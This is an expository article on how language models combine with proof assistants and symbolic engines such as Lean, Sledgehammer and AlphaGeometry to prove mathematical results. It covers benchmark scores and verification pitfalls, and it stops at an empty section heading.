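# Language models coupled with theorem provers: how combined systems propose, prove and check mathematical results

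## What a language model and a theorem prover each contribute

Neural theorem proving combines a neural network with a symbolic program, which follows the fixed rules of logic, to prove mathematical statements. The network is now almost always a language model, which is trained to continue text. It may write a single proof step, an intermediate result (a lemma), a plan, a whole proof or even the statement to prove, and the symbolic program carries out or rejects what it wrote. In 2024 such a system scored at medal level for the first time at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for secondary-school students (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Working mathematicians have since begun to use the technique. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) counts more than a dozen people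 in his research community who have verified their papers this way.

A language model alone cannot guarantee that a proof is correct, because it produces likely text, and a wrong proof can be very likely text. Skilled models have the same limitation. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the IMO in 2025 while reasoning entirely in ordinary language. Somebody still has to check such proofs, and expert readers miss errors. In 1994 the *Annals of Mathematics* published a negative answer, for dimensions four and up, to the Busemann–Petty problem, which asks whether one can compare the volumes of convex bodies by comparing their slices. The argument was wrong, and a 1999 paper proved the opposite for dimension four.

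A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), in which people write statements and proofs in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks each finished proof against the rules of the logic. Any statement whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Writing these proofs takes a lot of work because the user must justify every step down to definitions and earlier theorems, in far more detail than journals require.

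Automated theorem provers, such as E, Vampire and Z3, search for the proof themselves. They are fast, but according to Lean's official tutorial, such systems often trade guaranteed soundness for power and can have bugs. A larger problem is the number of possible proofs they have to search. If ten rules apply at every step, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step sequences. Often the number is infinite, because a proof needs an object that appears nowhere in the problem. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, suspected that a language model could help find such objects. Their example is proving 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath, a very bare formal system. The natural step is to find an expression B such that 3 + 2 = B and B = 5. The rules permit any expression for B. The useful one is 4 + 1, since the library defines 5 that way, but a mechanical search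 has no good way to single it out. A model trained on thousands of earlier proofs has a fair chance of writing it.

### One small proof in Lean

Lean is the proof assistant that most of the recent systems use. Here is a theorem in it, that "p and q" implies "q and p", with the proof still missing:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem, declares p and q to be propositions and, after the colon, gives the statement. The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, and the file counts as unfinished for as long as a `sorry` remains in it. At this point the proof state, meaning the hypotheses available and the goals still open, is:

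```
p q : Prop
⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p
```

The goal stands after the symbol ⊢. A tactic is a command that transforms the goal into simpler goals or closes it, and two tactics are enough here:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The tactic `intro h` assumes the left side of the implication and calls the assumption h. That changes the proof state to:

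```
p q : Prop
h : p ∧ q
⊢ q ∧ p
```

The term `h.right` is a proof of q, and `h.left` is a proof of p. The angle brackets pair them in that order, and `exact` submits the pair as a complete proof of the goal, which leaves no goals to prove.

The kernel never checks the tactics themselves. As Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official tutorial, explains, they are instructions for building a proof term, and the proof term is what the kernel checks. In this case it is short:

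```
fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type. The term above is a function that takes any proof of p ∧ q and returns a proof of q ∧ p; Lean's tutorial likens it to a function that swaps the elements of a pair. To check the proof, the kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement. This check is the same whether a person, a buggy tactic or a language model produced the term, so it is safe to take suggestions from an untrusted source.

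Now suppose a model skips the swap and writes `exact h` as its second line. Lean rejects it:

```
Type mismatch
  h
has type
  p ∧ q
but is expected to have type
  q ∧ p
```

Lean's type mismatch error shows the type of the term the model supplied and the type the goal required. People get this error too. Nair (2026), in *Function giving type mismatch on output*, asked Lean's chat forum about one while proving Lagrange's theorem for a college course. If a proof stops too early, for example after `intro h`, Lean gives a different error that lists the remaining goals.

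Longer proofs rest on earlier results, and in Lean those come mainly from Mathlib, the community's library of definitions and theorems. It held over 250,000 theorems and 120,000 definitions in December 2025, by Ju and Dong's count. Taylor puts it at more than two million lines, covering most undergraduate mathematics and much of what is taught in graduate school. If Mathlib lacks a concept, someone has to define it before anyone can state a theorem that uses it.

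### The loop, and where a model can enter it

Nearly every combined system runs some version of one loop: the model proposes, the symbolic program checks, and the result goes back as the starting point for the next proposal. GPT-f, the system that Polu and Sutskever built at OpenAI in 2020, shows it in a plain form. The program keeps a list of open goals, which at the start holds only the theorem. It takes one goal from the list and samples 32 candidate steps from the model. A Metamath verifier discards the invalid ones and computes what each valid step leaves to prove, and those new goals join the list. To decide which goal comes next, the program scores each by the steps t₁, …, tₙ that led to it:

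score = log P(t₁ | g₀) + … + log P(tₙ | gₙ₋₁)

Here P(t | g) is the probability the model assigned to step t at goal g. The search therefore follows the sequences of steps with the highest overall probability under the model, and in the standard setting it stops if it has found no proof after expanding 128 goals.

In its narrowest role, the model chooses only the next proof step. Ju and Dong credit this method with good exploration, since the search tries many tactics at each state and can merge states it has met before, but it is slow and needs constant interaction with the proof assistant. At the other extreme, the model writes the whole proof at once. This is quick and needs the proof assistant only at the end, but the model cannot see the intermediate proof states, and an early mistake can invalidate everything after it. Many newer systems reduce this problem by returning Lean's error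 messages to the model and asking for another version.

The model can also work between these extremes by writing a proof sketch, a formal outline that proves the target from intermediate statements. The proofs of those statements are still missing, and each gap is typically marked with `sorry`. Another prover, such as a second model or a hammer, then tries to fill the gaps. A hammer is a tool that sends a proof assistant's goal to automated theorem provers and turns their answer into a proof the assistant accepts.

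The model may instead add just one object, such as an extra point in a geometry problem. For example, a problem from the 1988 Putnam competition, the main mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America, asks for a proof that for all integers a, b ≥ 2 there are positive integers x, y, z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. In an experiment reported in *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 proposed x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, which left only routine work. Lean's tactic `linarith`, which handles linear inequalities, showed that the three numbers are positive, and `ring`, which handles algebraic identities, confirmed the equation.

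Lean can find some proofs as well as check them, using tactics such as `linarith` and `ring`. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) therefore simplifies a little when it assigns exploration to the AI and verification to Lean. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) measured how much such tactics matter by applying GPT-f's method to the same formal problems in Lean and in Metamath, which has no high-level tactics. The two versions used comparable computation in training and equal computation at test time. With one attempt per problem, the method solved 1.3% in Metamath and 24.6% in Lean. A simple search through a fixed list of Lean tactics, without a language model, solved 18.0%. Lean's own automation therefore probably accounted for most of what the combined system could do in 2021.

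The model often supplied a hint. One problem was to prove that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. The tactic `nlinarith`, which is for proving nonlinear inequalities, fails on this problem unaided. The model called the tactic and gave it the facts that a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative. The last fact gives 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2, so ab ≤ 1.

Finally, the model can write the statement. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text, both statements and proofs, into a formal language. Errors in the statement are more dangerous than errors in the proof, because the kernel rejects an incorrect proof but will certify a correct proof of the wrong statement. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning. One common test has a model translate the formal statement back into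 English for comparison, but Ju and Dong warn that models can miss subtle discrepancies. Taylor describes a middle way, "semi-autoformalization", in which a person guides the definitions and statements and the model does the rest. He describes fully automatic formalization of a paper as far from trivial in February 2026, with very poor code, and as dramatically better nine months later.

### Why the checker also supplies training data

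The proof assistant's verdicts can train the model as well as guide a search. For school exercises, a model can be graded by comparing its final number with the known answer, although the reasoning behind a correct number may still be wrong, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* site. A proof has no final number to compare. Hiring mathematicians to grade millions of attempts would be impractical, but a proof assistant can grade them automatically.

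Polu and Sutskever compared the situation to the board game Go, where the rules decide who won and a program can produce endless new games to learn from. They tried this on GPT-f in two ways. In the simpler one they let the system search for proofs of theorems in its training set, added the proofs it found to the training data, and trained again. Two rounds of this moved their 700-million-parameter model only from 42.6% to 43.2% of about a thousand validation theorems. In the other version they also labelled every goal the search had visited, P if the search had proved it and N if not, and trained the model to predict the label. The predictions then replaced the log-probability score. Since a step that leaves several goals helps only if all of them are provable, the value of a goal g was a product over g and its siblings:

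V(g) = ∏ f(g′)

where f(g′) is the model's probability that goal g′ gets the label P. With this addition the same two rounds brought the model to 47.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from better judgement about where to search, and that judgement drew on failures as well as successes.

Later systems take the idea much further through reinforcement learning, with the kernel's acceptance of a proof as the reward. Even an inaccurate translation can be useful for this training because, as Hubert and colleagues observe, a formal statement that misrepresents its source is still a valid problem that a system can try to prove or disprove. The reward depends only on validity, so it does not directly encourage interesting lemmas or proofs that a person can follow.

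### miniF2F, PutnamBench and pass@k

Most of the field's scores come from two collections of formal problems. One is miniF2F, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2021. It has 488 statements, half for validation and half for testing. It is only partly an olympiad benchmark, despite its reputation. Of the 244 test problems, 20 come from the IMO, 60 from American school competitions, and 130 from MATH, a collection of exercises in five grades of difficulty. The team wrote or gathered the rest. Few of the problems cover geometry or combinatorics, because formal libraries then had little support for them.

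PutnamBench, by Tsoukalas and colleagues, draws on the Putnam competition, so its problems also require analysis, linear algebra and abstract algebra. It began with 640 problems and now has 672 in Lean. Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer, such as "find all functions with this property", and so are not yet theorems. The older benchmark, miniF2F, includes the answer in the formal statement, which can remove most of the difficulty. PutnamBench keeps the answer separate, so researchers can test a system with or without it.

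Scores on both are usually reported as pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k independent attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. For s = 1%, that is about 27% with 32 attempts and practically certain with 8,192. Allowing many attempts is reasonable here because the kernel can pick out a correct proof without anyone reading the failed ones. But a score is hard to interpret without its k. On GPT-f's validation theorems, going from 2 attempts to 32 raised the result from 42.9% to 56.5%, and each doubling added less than the one before. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, solves 82.4% of miniF2F at a much smaller budget and 88.9% with 8,192 attempts. A model with 4 billion parameters reaches 89.8% with 2,048.

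*MerLean-Prover* (2026) counts a theorem as solved only if the Lean file builds without errors, the theorem keeps its original wording, no `sorry` appears anywhere in the chain of lemmas, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The last condition matters because a Lean user can declare anything an axiom. Lean's tutorial shows the danger by declaring a contradiction as an axiom and deriving 1 = 0 from it.

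Later systems have surpassed the early results. In 2020 GPT-f proved 56.2% of a held-out set of theorems from Metamath's library, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system, and Metamath's maintainers accepted 23 of its proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones. In 2021 the same approach proved 24.6% of miniF2F's problems in Lean at pass@1 and 29.2% at pass@8. Ju and Dong now regard that benchmark as effectively solved. When PutnamBench appeared in 2024, GPT-4 proved one of the 640 Lean problems, the 1988 problem described above, with ten attempts at each. The best result in any of the benchmark's three languages was four problems, in Isabelle.

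On 25 August 2026 the company Logical Intelligence solved all 672 problems in the Lean part of PutnamBench. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists four other systems that had the same score by September, one of them without being given the answers. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that its system called Lean 2,538 times per problem on average and 37,061 times on the hardest, at a mean cost of about $74. When a single run contains thousands of checks, pass@1 no longer describes one try at a proof, so money or computing time is a fairer basis for comparing systems.

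The run also revealed errors in the formal statements of 28 problems, about 4% of PutnamBench. People had written those statements by hand, and a second person had reviewed each one. The company checked the system's proposed corrections, and the benchmark's maintainers adopted all 28. Some earlier attempts at PutnamBench problems may therefore have failed because the formal statements were wrong.

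A perfect score on old competition problems can also reflect both recall of published solutions and the ability to find proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledged from the start that training on published English solutions could help a model indirectly, even though there were no formal proofs to copy. Such help is less likely with the 2025 Putnam problems because they are more recent. *MerLean-Prover*, which runs Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7 in a loop around Lean, proved all twelve of them. It also proved ten of the 23 problems in FormalQualBench.

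Newer tests cover graduate mathematics and beyond. Epoch AI tracks ProofBench, which keeps its 100 leaderboard problems private. A model gets up to 40 turns on each problem and can search Mathlib and run code. Lean's leaderboard, lean-eval, collects theorems that are hard to formalize but usually have a known proof. Anyone can submit new problems, which reviewers must approve.

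## AlphaGeometry: a model adds points and a deduction engine does the rest

In AlphaGeometry, the language model only proposes extra points to draw in a diagram, and a symbolic program makes all the deductions. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu et al., 2024) introduced the system, which solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past IMOs, compared with ten for the best earlier program.

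Formal libraries had so little support for geometry that a model had hardly any Lean geometry proofs to learn from. AlphaGeometry therefore used a small language from earlier geometry programs instead of Lean.

### The language and the engine

AlphaGeometry's language has nine basic kinds of statement, all about points, such as that two segments have the same length, that three points lie on a line, or that four points lie on a circle. For the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the premises are `triangle a b c; a b = a c` and the goal is `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, meaning that the angle between the lines BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. At most two conditions may define a point, so that it is the intersection of two existing lines or circles. A program can then draw the diagram one point at a time.

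The deduction engine has two parts. One is a deductive database, a set of rules of the form "if these facts hold, this one holds too", such as the rule that two lines perpendicular to the same line are parallel. The program tries the rules on the points of the diagram, adds whatever follows to its list of facts, and repeats the process.

The other part does what contestants call angle chasing, and it does it with linear algebra. Write s(AB) for the direction of the line AB, measured from the horizontal and counted modulo 180°. The statement ∠ABC = ∠XYZ then becomes

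s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ)

Ratios become linear too once one takes logarithms: AB : CD = EF : GH turns into log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. Each equation is a row in a matrix, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear systems, brings out what the rows imply together. Trinh and colleagues give an example with five quantities:

a − b = b − c
d − c = a − d
b − c = c − e

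The first equation puts b halfway between a and c, and the second puts d halfway between a and c. So b = d, although no equation contains both. The program finds this by using elimination to rewrite a, b and c in terms of d and e, then checking every combination of variables for new equalities.

The two parts exchange facts. If the database derives that AB is parallel to CD, the matrix gets a new row saying that their directions are equal, and any equality derived from the matrix is added to the database. The exchange stops when neither part can derive anything new. The facts collected by then are the deductive closure of the problem, and computing it usually takes seconds. On the 30 IMO problems, the database solved seven alone and 14 with the algebra. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on Euclidea, a newer engine of this type, which solved 16 of the 30 with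 both parts and none with only one.

The engine also records where each fact came from. Tracing these records back from the goal gives a proof that a person can read and the premises it used. In Problem 1 of the 2004 IMO, a point O is the midpoint of BC, but the trace showed that the proof didn't use this premise. The proof that three other points lie on a line works for any point O on BC.

### Adding a point

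The conclusion of a rule involves only points that appear in its premises, so an engine working on a triangle ABC will never derive a fact about a point D that isn't in the diagram. A fixed set of points allows only finitely many statements, so the engine eventually stops, and it may stop before reaching the goal.

Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Given AB = AC, the engine deduces what it can but does not reach ∠ABC = ∠BCA. The language model then proposes D, the midpoint of BC, so BD = DC and B, D and C lie on one line. The three sides of triangle ABD now match those of triangle ACD, since AB = AC, BD = DC and AD is shared. Hence ∠ABD = ∠DCA. Because D lies on BC, these angles are the same as ∠ABC and ∠BCA, which are therefore equal.

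Harder problems need several rounds of this cycle. In each round, the model takes the problem and the points added so far and generates one more construction, such as "construct point X so that ABCX is a parallelogram". The engine then runs again on the larger diagram. Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO took three added points. To limit the choice of points, the program uses beam search, which keeps only the most promising sequences of constructions. It keeps up to 512 sequences, samples 32 continuations of each, and runs for at most 16 rounds. A useless point wastes computing time but can't invalidate a proof, because constructing a point such as the midpoint of BC adds no assumptions about the original figure.

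### Training on random diagrams

No large collection of human proofs existed in this language, so the team generated proofs with a program. The program draws a random diagram, and the engine computes its deductive closure. For each fact in the closure, the program traces the premises and steps it depends on. It then identifies as auxiliary any point that appears in the proof but isn't needed to state the fact.

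In one of the paper's examples, the fact to prove is that HA is perpendicular to BC. The proof uses two points, D and E, that aren't needed to construct either line. The program moves D and E from the premises into the proof. This creates a problem that requires the solver to add two points, and the proof is its solution.

The team ran this on 100,000 processors for 72 hours, starting from nearly a billion random sets of premises. This produced about 500 million examples, of which 100 million remained after the team removed duplicates. Nine million of those contained an auxiliary point. Many apparent auxiliary points were unnecessary, so the program deleted them in every combination and reran the engine to see which ones the proof needed. The data included none of the 30 test problems, but it did include nearly 20 problems from an easier collection of 231.

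The model was small even for 2024, with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 words and symbols. It trained first on all 100 million proofs and then on the nine million with auxiliary points. Without the first stage, the score dropped from 25 to 21, even though the model's only job during a search is to add points. Whether a point is worth adding depends on what the engine can do with it, and the model probably learns that from the engine's own proofs.

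A general-purpose model was much less useful in the same role. The engine solved 14 problems alone, 15 when GPT-4 proposed the points, and 18 with a set of hand-written heuristics instead. Trinh and colleagues estimate that an average gold medallist would solve 25.9 of the 30. The comparison is rough because contestants read the problems in ordinary language, while AlphaGeometry received versions that people had translated for it. A coach of the United States team marked AlphaGeometry's solutions for 2000 and 2015 and recommended full scores.

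AlphaGeometry's method needs a way to generate random sets of premises and a symbolic engine that derives all it can from each set within seconds. Trinh and colleagues thought the method could extend to other areas of mathematics but expected the generator and engine to be hard to build there. Ju and Dong are more doubtful, saying that such systems may not transfer without substantial changes.

### AlphaGeometry2

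The 30 test problems were ones that AlphaGeometry's language could express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) counts all the geometry problems set at the IMO from 2000 to 2024. There are 45, or 50 after some are split in two. The original language can express 66% of these 50, and the original system solves 54%. AlphaGeometry2's language can express 88% (44 problems), and the system solves 84% (42 problems).

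Its larger language allows questions such as "find the angle", linear equations between angles or lengths, and statements about moving points, for instance that Z stays on a fixed line while X moves around a circle. It also allows a point to satisfy three or more conditions at once. Such a diagram generally can't be drawn point by point, so a program places the points roughly and adjusts their coordinates numerically until all the conditions hold. This worked for 43 of the 44 problems. The system still can't handle inequalities, solid geometry, nonlinear equations or problems about an arbitrary number of points.

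The new engine can also handle two names for the same point, which the first could not. Suppose that lines a and b meet at X and the task is to show that X lies on a circle ω. If a direct proof is hard, the model can instead propose a point X′ where line a meets ω. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on b, then X and X′ are both the intersection of a and b, so they are the same point and X lies on ω. This helps because X′ is on the circle from the start, so the theorems about angles in a circle apply to it.

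The engine is also far faster. The old one searched for similar triangles by trying combinations of points, and in the worst case the work grew with the eighth power of the number of points. The new one computes a symbolic "shape" for each triangle and stores it in a table, where similar triangles appear as repeated entries. The team also rewrote the core in C++. On 25 IMO problems that the engine cannot solve alone, the average running time fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. The extra speed also helps with training, because the engine generates the training data. AlphaGeometry2 trained on about 300 million theorems, half of them with auxiliary points. Yuclid, the geometry engine of the 2025 system Aristotle, follows the same general design as AlphaGeometry2's engine.

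Its language models, which build on Google's Gemini, receive the problem along with the facts the engine has proved, the further facts it could prove if the goal were true, and the facts that merely hold numerically in the diagram. Several beam searches run in parallel with different models and settings. For example, one has the model add a single point at a time, while another allows any number at once. When an attempt fails, the program saves to a shared store whatever it proved about the original points. If one search adds a point and proves that two of the original lines are parallel, all the others can use that fact, because it is true with or without the added point.

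With a single search tree the system solved 38 of the 50 problems, so sharing and the extra trees added four. On the older set of 30 the score went from 25 to 30. A good part of the rise from 54% to 84% therefore comes from problems that the first system could not represent. The models still depend heavily on search. Without a search tree, they solved two of the 26 problems that need auxiliary points when the team took only the most likely output, and nine when it took 32 varied samples.

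AlphaGeometry2 could state but did not solve the last problem from each of the 2018 and 2023 IMOs, which involve techniques such as inversion that its engine lacks. AlphaGeometry2 solved 20 of 30 especially hard problems that had been shortlisted for the IMO but never used in the contest.

### Problem 4 of the 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for Lean, could not easily attempt this problem. Hubert and colleagues explain that Mathlib had gaps in its coverage of topics such as inscribed circles, which made many olympiad geometry questions impractical even to state. AlphaGeometry2 solved the problem instead, and its solution counted towards the two systems' combined silver-medal score.

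Triangle ABC has AB < AC < BC, and I is the centre of its inscribed circle. X is the point on BC, other than C, such that the line through X parallel to AC touches that circle. Y is the point on BC, other than B, such that the line through Y parallel to AB touches it. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

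∠KIL is difficult because it combines two midpoints with the centre of the inscribed circle and has no simple expression in terms of the angles of ABC. Contestants typically use trigonometry or complex numbers, which the engine lacks. AlphaGeometry2 added one point, E, on the line BI with ∠AEB = 90°.

The triangle ABE now has a right angle at E and half of the angle ABC at B. The triangle YBI has the same half-angle at B and a right angle at I, so the two are similar. L is the midpoint of AB, the longest side of the right triangle ABE, so it is equally far from A and E, and the isosceles triangle ALE is similar to IPC. From the ratios of sides in these pairs, the engine derives that AKI is similar to BPY and ALI is similar to CPX. The two parts of ∠KIL, on either side of the line AI, are therefore equal to the angles at Y and X in the triangle PXY. The third angle of that triangle is ∠YPX,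 so ∠KIL and ∠YPX add up to 180°.

The system found this within 30 seconds. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that had selected the problems, gave it the full seven points.

### How much the language model contributes

The trained model helped the original engine solve eleven more problems, while hand-written heuristics helped it solve four more, so the model looked indispensable. There were early signs, though, that other methods could do some of the model's work. Wu's method, an algebraic procedure from the 1970s, turns the whole diagram into polynomial equations. In the comparison reported by Chervonyi and colleagues, AlphaGeometry's engine and Wu's method together solve 21 of the 30 problems without a neural network.

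*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, December 2025) went further with HAGeo, a system that runs on ordinary processors and solves 28 of the 30. HAGeo first computes coordinates for the diagram, then looks for coincidences that suggest points to add. Candidates include a point where three lines meet, a midpoint that lies on another line or circle, and the reflection of one point in another if it lands on a circle. The program picks one candidate at random, adds it, and repeats this for up to six rounds before running the deduction engine. It makes up to 4,096 such attempts per problem.

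More surprisingly, Duan and colleagues' baseline, which replaced the heuristics with random constructions, still solved 25 of 30 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry had reported. Their deduction engine alone solves 15. It is more than 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and, like AlphaGeometry2's, accepts two names for one point.

The 30 problems are also fairly easy by olympiad standards, so the team assembled 409 others with difficulty ratings from users of a mathematics platform. With 2,048 attempts each, random points solved 204 and the heuristics 263. With 8,192 attempts, random points still solved only 218 and the heuristics 287, so extra random attempts do not make up for choosing points poorly. Choosing them well matters more as problems get harder. Of the 65 problems at the two highest levels of difficulty, random points solved three and the heuristics nine.

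AlphaGeometry solved 177 of the 409 problems, but this was not a fair trial of its model, because the team cut its beam from 512 to 16 to fit the same machine and time limit, and AlphaGeometry had to use its own slower engine. Li and colleagues also tested models with their engine, Euclidea. Training an existing seven-billion-parameter mathematical model on only 100,000 synthetic problems raised the score from 16 to 22. The score was 17 when GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed the points.

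The scores on the 30 problems are easiest to compare engine by engine:

| Engine | What proposes the points | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGeometry | nothing | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry | GPT-4 | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry | hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | trained model | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | nothing | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | trained models, several searches | 30 |
| HAGeo | nothing | 15 |
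| HAGeo | random choice | 25 |
| HAGeo | numerical heuristics | 28 |
| Euclidea | nothing | 16 |
| Euclidea | trained 7-billion-parameter model | 22 |

Without added points, every engine stalls at about half the problems. The source of those points matters less than the 2024 result suggested. A fast engine with a few thousand random guesses does as well as the first trained model did, so much of that model's benefit came from reducing the search. HAGeo also solved the geometry problems of 2024 and 2025 in under 20 seconds each, including the one that AlphaGeometry2 had solved by adding the point E. It is still unclear whether a strong trained model would beat good heuristics on hard problems, because the first AlphaGeometry was the only trained model that Duan and colleagues ran on their 409 problems.

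### Translation and the missing kernel

AlphaGeometry's score of 25 may be one too high. Duan and colleagues count 24, because they found that the ninth step of its published proof of Problem 1 from 2020 assumes that three points lie on a line, which nothing before it establishes. The engine has no small kernel that would have caught this. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) describes its rules as "hard-coded as axiomatic truths", and a mistake in the program can pass into a proof.

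The other weak point is translating the problem into the formal language. People did this by hand for the first system. For AlphaGeometry2, the team showed Gemini a few dozen worked translations, asked it for five translations of each new problem, and then asked it to combine them. This gave correct translations of 33 of the 44 problems that the language can express. Chervonyi and colleagues say that the method makes almost no mistakes on easier problems, and that formalizing often means recasting a problem in a different form or settling an ambiguity, but they do not sort the eleven failures by cause. At the 2025 olympiad, the system took Problem 2 from plain text to a solution in 20 seconds.

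Duan and colleagues had less success using GPT-4o on a wider range of contests. Only about half of their problems could be written as a step-by-step construction, and fewer than 20% both converted automatically and passed a numerical check. This conversion step now has a benchmark, *NL2AGBench* (2026).

Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MechGeo*, went back to Lean, which addresses the lack of a kernel and also shows what goes wrong in translation. Their language model writes the problem in a compact geometry notation, and a fixed program turns that into Lean. A second component plans a geometric proof and converts selected steps into polynomial equations. To show that q = 0 follows from p₁ = 0, …, pₙ = 0, it asks a computer algebra program for multipliers c₁, …, cₙ such that

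q = c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ

Finding the multipliers can be hard, but checking the identity is routine, and Lean does the checking.

The system translated 43 past IMO problems into Lean and proved 29 of the translations. It disproved the other 14 with counterexamples, usually explicit coordinates that satisfy the premises but violate the conclusion. Lean confirmed both the proofs and the counterexamples. About a third of the translations were therefore false, although Lean had accepted all of them as well formed. After experts corrected these 14 translations, the system proved them all. It also proved Problem 2 of the 2026 IMO.

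Shen and colleagues trace such errors to details that a diagram shows but the text omits. "D lies on BC" can mean that D is anywhere on the line, on the segment including its endpoints, or strictly between B and C. The text rarely states that B and C are different points. Many of Mathlib's definitions still make sense when the two points coincide, so Lean gives no error if that condition is missing. Wrong translations that happen to be true have no counterexample, so the team relied on people to catch them by comparing the formal statement with the original.

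## Draft, Sketch, and Prove: a model writes the outline and automated provers fill the gaps

AlphaGeometry's engine works only on geometry. For other subjects, the nearest equivalent is a hammer, a tool that passes goals to general automated theorem provers. The oldest and best-known hammer is Sledgehammer, in Isabelle. In 2022 researchers began to combine it with language models, first by letting a model decide when to call it, and then by having a model outline a whole proof and using Sledgehammer to prove the individual steps.

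### How a hammer works

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which an Isabelle user states that if 4 divides a natural number a, then 2 divides a, and calls Sledgehammer to prove it. Sledgehammer has to find the relevant facts in the library, translate the problem for the external provers, run them, and turn any answer into a proof that Isabelle accepts.

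The library may hold hundreds of thousands of facts, but the provers can handle only hundreds. *Hammering towards QED* (Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2016) describes an old selection method called MePo, which starts from the symbols in the goal. It gives each fact a score of roughly r/(r + i), where r is the number of relevant symbols in the fact and i the number of irrelevant ones. If the goal involves divisibility, the theorem that divisibility is transitive gets a perfect score because it contains no other symbols. MePo then adds the symbols of the best facts to its list of relevant symbols and repeats the process. Other methods find theorems similar to the goal and favour the facts used in their proofs.

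The hammer then translates the goal and the selected facts into a simpler logic, because Isabelle and Lean have richer logics than most automated provers. Many automated provers use first-order logic, where "for all" can range over objects but not over functions or properties. The provers assume that the goal is false and look for a contradiction. Here they assume that 4 divides a and 2 does not. Since 2 divides 4, transitivity implies that 2 divides a, which contradicts the assumption.

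Sledgehammer records which facts the external prover used and passes them to a smaller prover inside Isabelle, which finds the proof again. Isabelle therefore doesn't rely on the external prover being correct. The user gets one line, `by (meson dvd_trans even_numeral)`, which names the smaller prover and the two facts.

*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeanHammer, the first general-purpose hammer for Lean, which uses a small language model to select facts. It proved 30.1% of 500 theorems held out from Mathlib, and 41.0% when given the facts from the human proofs instead, so poor selection lowered its success rate by about eleven percentage points. Even with the right facts, it failed on most of the theorems. Some goals use features of Lean's type theory that the translation can't handle, and others need induction or arithmetic, which its provers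 don't support. Once an external prover had succeeded, rebuilding the proof in Lean rarely failed.

Rebuilding is still necessary, because some hammers use translations that can make a false statement provable. For example, the standard input format for automated provers requires every type to have at least one element, but Lean allows empty types. The prover therefore accepts "If every x has property P, then some x has property P", which is false in Lean when the type is empty. Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026), in *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, handle this by proving the empty case separately when the prover's argument depends on the type having an element. *Lean-auto* (2025) describes a translation tool that can rebuild proofs from only some provers. With the others, Lean marks the goal as solved but warns that the proof relies on the prover's output.

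### Thor: learning when to call the hammer

Language models of the time were bad at choosing useful facts from a library, the task hammers do best. In *Thor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that a model's proof steps advanced the proof only 1.9% of the time when they cited library facts, compared with 28.2% when they cited none. The model could read only a few thousand characters at once, too few to hold the more than 200,000 theorems in Isabelle's main archive of proofs.

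Thor hands such steps to Sledgehammer. To prepare the training data, the team took existing proofs and replaced each step that Sledgehammer could do with a marker that means "call the hammer". In a proof that √2 is irrational, for example, one step cites two library facts to show that a is even. The training data has only the marker in place of that step, so Thor's model learns when to call the hammer without having to learn which facts to cite. Otherwise Thor searches the same way as GPT-f, one step at a time.

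On 3,000 theorems from the archive, the model alone proved 39.0% and Sledgehammer alone proved 25.7%. Run separately, the two proved 48.8% between them. Thor proved 57.0%, and the additional 8.2 points come from proofs that needed both. A variant whose model also learned to name the facts did slightly worse, at 55.4%. On miniF2F's test problems, Thor raised the model's score from 24.2% to 29.9%.

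### A sketch with two gaps

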